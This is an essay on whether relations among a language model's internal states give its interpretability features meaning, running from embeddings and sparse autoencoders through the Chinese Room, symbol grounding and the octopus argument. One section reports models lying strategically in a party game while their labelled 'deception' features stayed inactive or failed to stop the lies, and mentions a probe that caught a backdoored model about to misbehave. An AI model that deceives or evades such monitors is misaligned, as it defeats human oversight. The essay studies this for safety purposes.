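# Whether internal relations between symbols give a language model's features meaning

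## What it means for a feature to have content

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks compute their outputs, have found patterns in those numbers that vary with recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, gender bias and deception. Researchers who name a pattern after its subject are claiming that something inside the network stands for that subject. Philosophers dispute whether anything inside a network can stand for something. The numbers are densely related to one another, and some theories of meaning hold that such relations are enough to give symbols meaning. The best-known argument against this view is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates symbols he cannot read.

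### From text to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this process for word2vec, a simpler predecessor of today's models. Given the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", the algorithm moves the vector for "apricot" a little towards the vector for the neighbouring word "jam", and a little away from the vectors for randomly drawn words such as "Tolstoy". Training uses only text and never involves an actual apricot, but after enough of it, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

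Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next token, but they also update the vectors as they process text. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation at any layer (the vector computed by that point) as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention modules within the layers carry information from one position in the text to another, so "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". MLP blocks transform the vector at each position separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

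None of these parts of the model is labeled with a meaning. The vocabulary list pairs a number with the string "apricot" but doesn't link either to the fruit. Looking at single entries of a vector rarely helps either. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation on the running sum shared by the layers singles out individual axes, so an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing. The rotation would change every number in the vector but preserve the distances and angles between vectors. Individual axes do matter inside the MLP blocks, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

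The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is cosine similarity. It is computed by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin work an example in which the entries are raw counts of how often each word occurs near "computer", "data" and "pie" in Wikipedia.

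| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |

For "cherry" and "information" the products add up to 2×3325 + 8×3982 + 442×5 = 40,716. The vectors' lengths multiply to about 2,293,000, so the cosine is 0.018, compared with 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

The two cosines look right to anyone who knows the words, but they would stay the same if we erased the names of the rows and columns. A person who saw only the numbers would learn that the bottom two rows resemble each other and that the top row is unlike either. The dispute is over whether that is already a little bit of meaning or none.

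### Features and the tools for finding them

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and circuit nodes among the things called features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Most commonly, a feature is a direction or a single neuron that researchers treat as one unit of what the model encodes. They mostly prefer directions, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that are nearly at right angles.

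Barez and colleagues use a more demanding definition, on which a feature belongs to a concept and its activation must both predict that concept and causally affect how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. This is a sensible standard for engineering, but it assumes that the feature belongs to a concept, so nobody can use it to argue that the feature has one.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether it is positive or negative, from a language model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property, but later layers may not use that information. A flexible enough probe may also succeed by computing the property itself, even if the language model does not.

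Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and watching what changes. The vector is often the average activation over texts that show some behaviour minus the average over texts that do not. Steering can also turn a single feature up or down. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic held a Claude 3 Sonnet feature they had named "transit infrastructure" at five times its usual maximum. When asked for the best way to the grocery store down the street, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

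That feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many directions at once. The largest set that Anthropic's team learned for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million directions. The directions are numbered but have no names. People, or more often other language models, name them later by reading the texts on which each direction is active.

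With each of these tools, people supply the name for the concept. They write the labels used to train a probe, read the texts that activate an autoencoder's direction, or notice that a steered answer mentions a bridge. A name can be accurate without being evidence that the relations inside the model would have picked out that concept by themselves.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what the state is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post written for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a map, whose lines are the vehicle and whose territory is the content. The post also points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. In a well-known 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that networks "consist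 of meaningful, understandable features", which puts features inside the model. In a later paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the colour red and a dog's snout as examples of features, which puts them out in the world. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain that the distinction matters because finding out which contents a model represents and finding out which of its states carry them require different methods. A direction in activation space is at most a vehicle, so finding one does not establish what, if anything, it represents.

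Something that has content can be wrong, as when a map puts a river in the wrong place. The philosophical notion of representation requires this possibility of error, unlike the engineering one. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), engineers call any internal encoding a representation if the model can do something useful with it. Philosophers want to know what makes it an encoding of one thing and not another, and correlation does not settle that. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. If the state is about whatever activates it, then it is about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, and its response to the horse is not an error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

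The word "content" also covers two things, inferential role and reference. A symbol's inferential role is the pattern of inferences and transitions it takes part in, and its reference is its link to the thing it stands for. Two symbols can have the same referent but different inferential roles. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of Tom, who may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, even though "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman.

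Dennett's example of a vending machine shows that what an internal state is about, so far as it is about anything, can change while the mechanism stays the same. The machine is built in the United States to accept quarters, and it enters a certain state whenever someone inserts a good coin. It is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness and metal. The machine works exactly as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and an American quarter counts as a slug.

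The distinction between role and reference matters for language models because relations among a model's states seem much better suited to supplying roles than referents. A model's feature for water might connect in all the right ways to its features for rain, thirst and ice. Those connections may satisfy someone who thinks meaning is role, but someone who thinks meaning requires reference will still ask what connects these features to actual water.

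One easy way for a state to get a referent is for people to give it one. Dennett and Haugeland set out the common view that the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use them that way. The same is true of maps and encyclopedias, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists pictures and signposts. Their content is derived, meaning that an interpreter gives it to them. On this view, beliefs have original content, which nobody had to give them.

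A language model's printed sentences have derived content because people read them as English. A feature also has derived content once a researcher names it, much as a pin does once somebody sticks it in a map and labels it "hotel". It is an open question whether the feature had any content of its own before it was named. Dennett and Haugeland consider it more promising to deny that mental representations have any special, original kind of aboutness that maps lack. Even on that view, one still has to explain what fixes the content of a given state. In the vending machine's case, the content depends partly on whether the machine is used in Panama.

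### What counts as an internal relation

An internal relation is a relation among the model's own states. Examples include distances and angles between activations, co-activation (the tendency of two features to be active together), and causal links, as when one feature's activity at an early layer raises or lowers another's at a later layer. The vectors for input tokens and the probabilities for output tokens also count as internal, as long as a token is treated only as an item in the vocabulary.

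An account based only on internal relations can't appeal to sensors or actions, because both connect a model's states to its surroundings. It can't appeal to training history either. People wrote the training text, and many of them had seen rivers and dogs. If that history gives the model's states their content, the content has an external source, even though the finished model receives only tokens. Human use is also excluded, and this rule is the easiest to break by accident, because anyone who inspects a feature that is active on the token "Paris" reads the token and thinks of the city without noticing. The feature's activity on that token is an internal fact, but what "Paris" names is a fact about the people who speak the language.

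Many current models take in images and act through software tools, so their features have more possible sources of content. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that many features of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in text and in pictures. A feature that becomes active on photographs of a bridge is causally connected to a bridge through a camera. A text-only model, whose training data, inputs and outputs are all text, is therefore the clearest test case for the claim about internal relations. The test is still imperfect, because a text-only model has a history and users like any other model, and a philosopher who wants to set those aside must argue for doing so.

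### Having content and knowing which

Whether a feature has content is a separate question from whether a researcher is entitled to say what that content is. Egyptian hieroglyphs had content during the centuries when nobody could read them, and a feature might likewise have content that no present method recovers. A feature might also be a reliable sign for researchers without representing anything. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, for example, but the rash is not about measles in any sense that would allow it to misrepresent the disease.

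The second question is the more pressing one for AI safety. Researchers would like to detect deception by monitoring a model's internal states, but a feature labelled "deception" may not be active when the model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models into a party game at a moment when lying about one's faction was the way to win, and every model lied at least once. In the model whose features they monitored, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. In a second model, they turned more than a hundred deception-related features up and down, and it kept lying. They could, however, use a feature labelled for bananas to stop the model from mentioning bananas.

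The team calls these findings preliminary, and some models played only twice. It offers two explanations: the labels are inaccurate, or strategic deception is spread over computations that no single feature captures. The banana result suggests a more specific version of the first, that a feature labelled "deception" may track deception as a topic. A model that lies about its faction is not writing about that topic. Williams and colleagues add that the concept of deception needs care. On the standard philosophical view, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. This excludes jokes, fiction and honest error, though all of these produce false sentences. "Deception" could therefore be a fair label for a feature that tracks the topic, false statements, or an intention to mislead, and a safety monitor needs one that tracks the intention.

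Researchers can detect misbehavior without labeling features. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing earns 50%, and its makers didn't need to know what the activations meant. We can judge such a detector by its test results, but only for conditions like those of the tests. People who rely on a "deception" label expect the feature to activate whenever the model deceives, including in situations nobody has tried. They have good reason to expect this only if the feature represents deception.

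## Thought experiments from the Chinese Room to the octopus

John Searle aimed the Chinese Room at programs like those Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't state this, because Schank's team had given it a "script", encoded information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the stories and that it explained how people understand them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this position strong AI and set out to refute it.

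### The argument

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He receives three batches of it, with English rules for matching symbols in the second batch with symbols in the first, and for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to the third. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well, but he knows what the English stories are about.

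In the Chinese case, Searle does everything the computer does but doesn't understand any of the Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces the reasoning to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

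Searle means the argument to cover any purely formal procedure, not just Schank's programs, and it carries over easily to a language model. With enough time and paper, a person could do by hand the arithmetic that turns a list of token numbers into a probability for each possible next token. That person could calculate that two vectors have a cosine of 0.996 without learning that one of them belongs to the word "information".

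Searle's diagnosis is that formal symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics covers what they mean. By 1984 he had turned the diagnosis into an argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
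4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The argument depends most on its third premise, but it is not obvious what is supposed to support that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the room as the evidence, whereas Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* calls the premise a "simple logical truth", which would need no evidence. The claim that syntax is not the same thing as semantics does look like a matter of definition, since logicians specify the symbols and rules of a formal language first and supply an interpretation separately. But the premise also claims that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and one thing can suffice for another even though their definitions have nothing in common. The everyday meaning of "hot" doesn't mention molecules, but a gas is hot if its molecules move fast enough. The second claim therefore needs an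 argument, and the room serves as that argument.

Applied to a language model, the third premise implies that relations among the model's own states can't give those states content. The man in the room reports only that he doesn't know what the symbols mean, which is a weaker claim. The symbols do have meaning, because Chinese speakers wrote and read them. Searle accepts this derived content, but he claims that a computer has no other kind and that any aboutness it appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. In later summaries he also ties meaning closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who rejects that tie can hold that a program creates understanding without creating any experience of understanding.

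### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

Searle presented the argument at several universities before he published it, and the most common objection was the systems reply. It holds that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. The man does the job of a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand Chinese on its own.

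Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still has no idea which squiggle means "hamburger". Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

Searle's inference from "I don't understand" to "no part of me understands" is missing a step. It would be valid if people had every ability that their parts have, but they don't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the brain solve tensor equations to guide the hand, but most people who catch cricket balls couldn't solve one themselves. In the original version of his argument, Searle makes the opposite mistake of concluding that the whole doesn't understand because one part doesn't. People understand English even though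 no single neuron does.

The philosopher David Cole illustrates the gap between the man and the system by considering what the conversation would be like. Schank's programs only took questions about a story. A system that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and its answers would not be about Searle. They would depend on the program and its data, not on his memories or opinions. If anybody understands these questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so his sincere report that he doesn't understand them is not evidence about whether anyone else does. Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, imagines a Chinese speaker's brain protesting, like the man in the room, that it just fires neurons, and asking what that has to do with understanding Chinese.

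Searle's second answer is that even if there are two subsystems in the man, they are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But his opponents deny exactly this, and the man's testimony can't settle it for the reason just given. Searle has a stronger argument when he accuses them of begging the question too. Their evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the room was meant to test whether giving the right answers is enough. He adds that one can describe a stomach as processing information, so if input, output and a program in between were sufficient, stomachs would understand things.

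Both sides of this exchange are arguing about whether the man, the man with his book, or a second mind sharing his head does the understanding. Settling that would not explain what makes a particular squiggle mean "hamburger". *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard replies for disputing who understands without defining understanding.

The same paper points out that the rulebook must contain procedures, such as rules for carrying digits. An interrogator could ask, in Chinese, for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers, and no book can list all the answers. In a book with such procedures, the numerals are related to one another much as the numbers are. Whenever two numbers add up to a third, the rules lead from the symbols for the first two to the symbol for the third. The idea that such relations are enough to make a symbol stand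 for something is much more tempting for numbers than for hamburgers.

### Rapaport: making meanings part of the system

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, offers an account of where the meaning comes from. He rejects Searle's third premise and holds that syntax suffices for semantics. He starts from the textbook definitions. Syntax is the study of relations among symbols, which he calls "markers" so as not to assume that they mean anything. Semantics is the study of relations between markers and their meanings. He then combines the markers and the meanings into one set and treats everything in it as a marker. The semantic relations are then relations among markers, and therefore syntactic.

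Rapaport argues that human learners also link words to internal representations of things. A child learns the word "tree" when somebody points at a tree and says the word. Light from the tree produces activity in the visual part of the child's brain, and the sound produces activity in the auditory part. The child associates these two patterns of nerve activity with each other, while the tree itself stays outside the brain. Rapaport describes a similar program called Cassie, which builds a network of nodes from the sentences and pictures it receives and links the nodes for words to the nodes for what is in the pictures. He thinks Searle's room is no different in principle. If somebody sent in a hamburger with the right squiggle attached, the hamburger would be in the room, and its link to the squiggle would be internal as well.

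His second argument is a regress. People often understand one domain in terms of another, as when a logician interprets a formal language using a set of objects. The second domain must also be understood, perhaps in terms of a third. The chain must end in a domain that people understand only in terms of itself, which for Rapaport means knowing how to manipulate its symbols. In Cassie's network, a node's meaning consists essentially of its relations to all the other nodes. He says the account applies to artificial neural networks.

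A reviewer of Rapaport's paper objected that his account still depends on a link to the world. The word "tree" gets its meaning by association with a representation of a tree, and that is a representation because it is related to something external. Rapaport replies that these links are merely causal, and that we can explain the part an internal marker plays in the agent's thinking without considering where the marker came from.

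That is a fair reply to the question of how an agent gets from one thought to the next, but a weak one to the question of what the thoughts are about. When the vending machine moved from the United States to Panama, the coin it was for changed even though its internal relations stayed the same. Rapaport's proposal gives each symbol an inferential role and sets reference aside. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, defends Searle against an earlier argument of Rapaport's, objecting that the argument convinces only because it assumes the foundations of strong AI.

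The proposal is also weaker for a text-only model than for Cassie. In Cassie's case, and the child's, one group of markers comes from pictures or from sight, which makes them plausible stand-ins for trees. All of a text-only model's vectors come from text, so it can't combine the words with their meanings, and the proposal has to rely entirely on the idea that relations within a single domain are already meaning. Rapaport has since used Helen Keller as a real case, claiming in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007) that a computer can come to understand language the way she did. But Keller grasped what words were for while her teacher spelled "water" into one hand and water ran over the other, so she too had a second group of markers.

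### The robot reply

If the computer's symbols lack meaning because it has no contact with the world, the natural solution is to give it some. The robot reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers, pick them up and perhaps cook them. Its symbols would then be connected to things much as a child's words are.

Searle makes two points against the robot reply. First, anyone who gives this reply has conceded that understanding is more than manipulating formal symbols, because the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. Second, he changes the thought experiment by placing the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. Searle concludes that the sensors have added nothing to the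 man's understanding.

The second point has the same weakness as the memorised rulebook, since it takes the man's ignorance to be the system's ignorance. Jerry Fodor, who helped create the computational theory of mind that Searle was attacking, also objected that a link from a camera to a symbol through a puzzled man may be the wrong kind of causal link. It doesn't follow that every kind is wrong, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

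The first point matters most for internal relations, and it seems correct. Supporters of the robot reply agree with Searle that symbols cut off from the world have no meaning, but disagree with him about whether a camera would help. Tim Crane, who ends up with a version of the reply, says that the symbols could begin to have meaning if the world affected the room, and grants that thinking then can't be just symbol manipulation. The robot reply therefore doesn't support the claim that a text-only model's features have content purely because of how they are related. It supports a claim about models with other inputs.

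### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third premise. In January 1990, *Scientific American* published an article by Searle, followed by one in which the Churchlands described the "luminous room". In their thought experiment, someone doubts James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He moves a magnet around, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong and that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

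The man's observation is accurate, but his conclusion is false. Waving a magnet by hand does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Steven Pinker thinks the lesson is about speed. He says Searle has slowed computation down to the pace of a man turning pages, and at that pace people no longer recognise it as understanding. Tim Maudlin thinks speed is irrelevant, since nothing about thinking seems to require it to be fast. The analogy still holds without the point about speed. Its general lesson is that people can fail to recognise what a process amounts to when they meet it in an unfamiliar form.

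Physicists can explain the man's mistake to him because they have a theory of which electromagnetic waves are visible and why. Nobody has a comparable theory of how relations among symbols produce meaning, so the luminous room shows only that Searle can't treat the third premise as obvious. The premise may still be true. The Churchlands themselves agreed that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought the brain works by transforming vectors and that a system of rules for symbols does the wrong sort of computation. Their view is more interesting now than in 1990 because a transformer does transform vectors, although a person could also carry out those transformations by hand.

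David Chalmers parodies another step of Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody works because carrying out a recipe involves flour and an oven, just as a running program involves a physical machine with causes and effects. But Searle had anticipated this point in 1980, when he argued that the physical details of a computer can't be what matters to strong AI, because the same program could run on water pipes. A defender of Searle can also reply that the crumbliness comes from the flour, and that carrying out the recipe with wet cement would not produce it. Chalmers has to maintain that meaning depends on the pattern of causes and not on the material, and the parody does not establish that.

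### Learning from a dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a psychologist who sided with Searle, restated the problem so that it doesn't depend on the man or the system. In his version, you have to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. When you look up a string of symbols, you find only more strings to look up. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* compares this to a merry-go-round that never stops at what anything means.

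Harnad describes two versions of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. In the first, you already speak another language. This is very hard, but cryptologists have done something like it with ancient scripts and secret codes. Harnad thinks they succeeded because they already had a language and knew what the world was like. In the second version, Chinese is to be your first language, and you have only the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same situation. The symbol grounding problem is his name for the question of how such symbols could ever connect to anything but other symbols.

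A dictionary is a better analogy for a text-only model's situation than Searle's room. Searle's rulebook is a set of instructions, and readers tend to think about the clerk who follows them. A dictionary consists of relations among words, and the dispute is about whether such relations can supply meaning. The dictionary analogy also allows for degrees of outside knowledge, from none to that of a full human life. The cryptologist's success shows that the relations in a text contain a great deal of information about what its symbols stand for, provided that the reader brings some knowledge from elsewhere. Harnad never says how much is needed, and a learner with a small number of anchors (words whose referents somebody has supplied) might be able to work out the rest.

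Harnad's own solution connects symbols to the senses. Learners first form internal copies of what reaches their senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. They then learn detectors for the features that distinguish horses from things they might confuse with horses. The word "horse" names the category that the detector picks out. Learners can define further symbols by combining ones they already have, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is from a description. On Harnad's account, the sensory copies alone are no more about horses than the image in a camera is. He holds that a symbol needs both the connection to the senses and a place in a system where symbols combine into descriptions.

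He also didn't have neural networks in mind when he posed the problem. He defined a symbol system strictly, as one that manipulates arbitrary tokens by explicit rules, and argued that networks don't qualify. He hoped networks would learn the detectors. A language model fits neither role neatly. It is a network, but it learns only from how symbols occur with one another. The dictionary problem seems to apply to it whatever one calls its internal states.

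### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller adapted these ideas to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. It notices which words occur in similar contexts and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

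Bender and Koller allow that O may get away with small talk. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that these words appear in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B often responded to messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply, and A is satisfied because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test here if A survived long enough to notice.

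The octopus story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. They define understanding as the process of getting from *e* to *i*. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. A system trained on text alone is given only the expressions, so it has nothing from which to learn how they pair with intents. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, which anyone who thinks meaning is something else can reject. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for instance, hold that much of meaning is the role a concept plays among other concepts.

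Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment differs from Searle's Chinese Room in two ways. Searle imagined programmers writing the rules, while Bender and Koller consider a system that has to build its own rules from text. They also predicted that the answers of the octopus, O, would break down, whereas Searle granted that the room's would be perfect. Their prediction makes part of their argument testable. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a plea for help that mentioned a bear and some sticks.

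The prediction has not held up. Language models now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they can explain how a hamburger differs from the word "hamburger". Many of them were also trained on pictures, but text-only models have far outperformed GPT-2 too. They learned from much more text than two castaways could produce, including a lot about bears. Either more can be learned from the relations among words than Bender and Koller thought, or good advice requires less understanding. Searle would choose the second explanation, since his argument began with a system whose answers are flawless.

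Without the bear example, the argument rests on the coconut example. Bender and Koller say that O couldn't pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects. They are right that nobody has ever shown O which object is which, but it is harder to say whether O could work it out. Suppose someone lowers a coconut, a rope and a nail into the water. O knows from the messages that coconuts are hard and have liquid inside. But "hard" and "liquid" are also just words to O, so it can't check one word at a time. It would have to match all its words to things at once, so that the pattern among the words fitted the pattern among the things. Bender and Koller assume that this is hopeless, and the only reason they give is that O was never told which words go with which things.

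Bender and Koller also imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the software site GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the model never sees. This case is cleaner than the octopus but in one way less convincing, because programmers fill their code with tests that state what a function should return. In practice, then, the text contains some of the input-output pairs that the model supposedly lacks. Inputs and outputs can appear in a text because they are made of symbols, unlike the coconuts in the octopus case. Numbers and hamburgers differed in the same way in Searle's rulebook.

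### Whether learned representations change the argument

Some recent writers think the Chinese Room is out of date. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, distinguishes thought experiments that depend on the logic of a situation from those that depend on a picture of how some system works. A trolley problem is the first kind, because replacing the trolley with a driverless car makes no difference. Kim puts the Chinese Room closer to the second kind. Its readers picture a fixed book, written in advance, in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other. They also picture a man who can't tell whether a question is about geography or feelings.

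Language models match neither picture well. Their rules come from training, and nobody writes them down. A small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, learned a method based on Fourier transforms that its makers had not programmed. Tokens start as arbitrary numbers, and training gives them distances and directions relative to one another. Parts of this structure resemble the structure of what the text was about, and different models tend to learn similar structures. On the man's ignorance of his own work, Kim cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The most capable model named the concept about 20% of the time.

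Kim correctly says that none of this refutes Searle. Searle's claim covers any purely formal principles put into the computer, and distances between vectors are formal. If syntax can't suffice for semantics, adding these distances doesn't change that. The man can calculate them from the numerals on his worksheets and find that the vectors for two squiggles lie close together, but he can't learn from this that both squiggles name landforms.

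The contrast with 1980 is also smaller than Kim suggests. Kim describes the original rulebook as capturing almost none of the world's structure, but the first batch of symbols in Searle's room was a Schank script, written to record how ordering, eating and paying are related. A rulebook that can do arbitrary sums must also reflect the structure of arithmetic. Searle knew that the symbols in his room were elaborately connected, and he thought the connections made no difference.

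The new findings offer a candidate for what the systems reply left out. If the distances among a model's vectors for cities mirror the distances among the cities, there is a structural correspondence, meaning a mapping from inner states to outer things that preserves the relations among them. One can then propose that a vector is about Paris because of its place in an arrangement that matches the map. This proposal differs from the view that syntax is enough by itself, because it also requires a match between the model and the world. It is attractive for text-only models because the model needs only the right internal relations, not a camera.

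The idea that internal relations give a model's features meaning is still only a proposal. Kim notes that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a difficulty specific to geometry: two models can have similar arrangements of internal states even though they are sensitive to different properties of their inputs. If so, an arrangement that matches the map of France might also match other things, and something besides the arrangement has to make it a map of France.

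### What imagined cases can settle

Searle's thought experiment led Daniel Dennett to invent a label, "intuition pump", which the New Statesman (2024) explains as a name for stories that work by prompting a gut reaction and not by formal reasoning. People often use the label as an insult, but such a story can refute a claim that something is always sufficient. That takes only one counterexample, which can be imaginary if everybody can see that the case is possible and what is true in it. The Chinese Room refutes the claim that whoever carries out a program for Chinese thereby understands Chinese, though hardly anyone now defends that claim.

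People can't tell just by imagining the Chinese Room whether the system as a whole understands or whether the symbols themselves have meaning. Searle finds it obvious that a man and some bits of paper don't jointly understand anything. Ned Block replied in 1980 that intuitions about which things can think are sometimes worth overruling, and Pinker recalls a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that creatures with heads full of meat can think. People with opposite intuitions have disagreed about the room since 1980, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read.

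The dictionary and the octopus are better thought experiments because they raise a question that doesn't depend on intuitions about minds. Given only the relations among a set of words, how many ways of assigning the words to things fit those relations equally well? A clever enough octopus could find the right assignment if there were only one. If there were thousands, it could not tell which was right, and the relations alone would not make "coconut" refer to coconuts. The number depends on how the words and the things are actually arranged.

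## Theories of meaning that look inside and outside the system

The number of ways to pair words with things matters only if a word needs such a pairing to mean something. According to some theories of meaning, it doesn't, because a symbol's meaning lies in what a thinker does with it. These theories fit most naturally with the idea that a model's internal relations could be enough for meaning. According to rival theories, meaning depends on things outside the thinker, mainly a word's history among the people who use it. Most of this debate is about the words a model writes. Features are a harder case because people have never used them in speech or writing.

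### The role of "and"

According to conceptual role semantics, a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in an agent's mental life. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes perception, thought and decision-making in that life, and extends the idea to symbols inside a computer or a brain. A symbol's role includes both what it caused and what it would have caused in other circumstances. An account based only on internal relations must leave out perception.

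Block (1998), in the Routledge version of the same entry, also excludes causes and effects that are irrelevant to meaning. A happy thought may strengthen someone's immune system, but that effect isn't part of the thought's meaning. In a neural network, nearly every state slightly affects many later ones, so someone has to decide which effects count. Choosing the effects that fit the state's meaning would be circular, because the effects were supposed to explain the meaning.

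The theory works best for the word "and". Two rules govern it:

- Introduction: from P and Q taken together, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P, and likewise infer Q.

In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, David Chalmers says that a mental symbol picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting the compound, and accepting the compound leads to accepting each part. "Or" has a different pattern, because P alone is enough to infer "P or Q", but "P or Q" is not enough to infer P. If someone used the mark "%" according to the rules for conjunction, "%" would mean "and" in their notation. They would not need to have encountered an object called "and", because there is no such object.

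Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept all this but object that the same pattern turns up in things that mean nothing. An electrical AND gate outputs a high voltage exactly when both its inputs are high. It expresses conjunction only if the voltages stand for things that can be true or false, and the pattern doesn't make them stand for such things.

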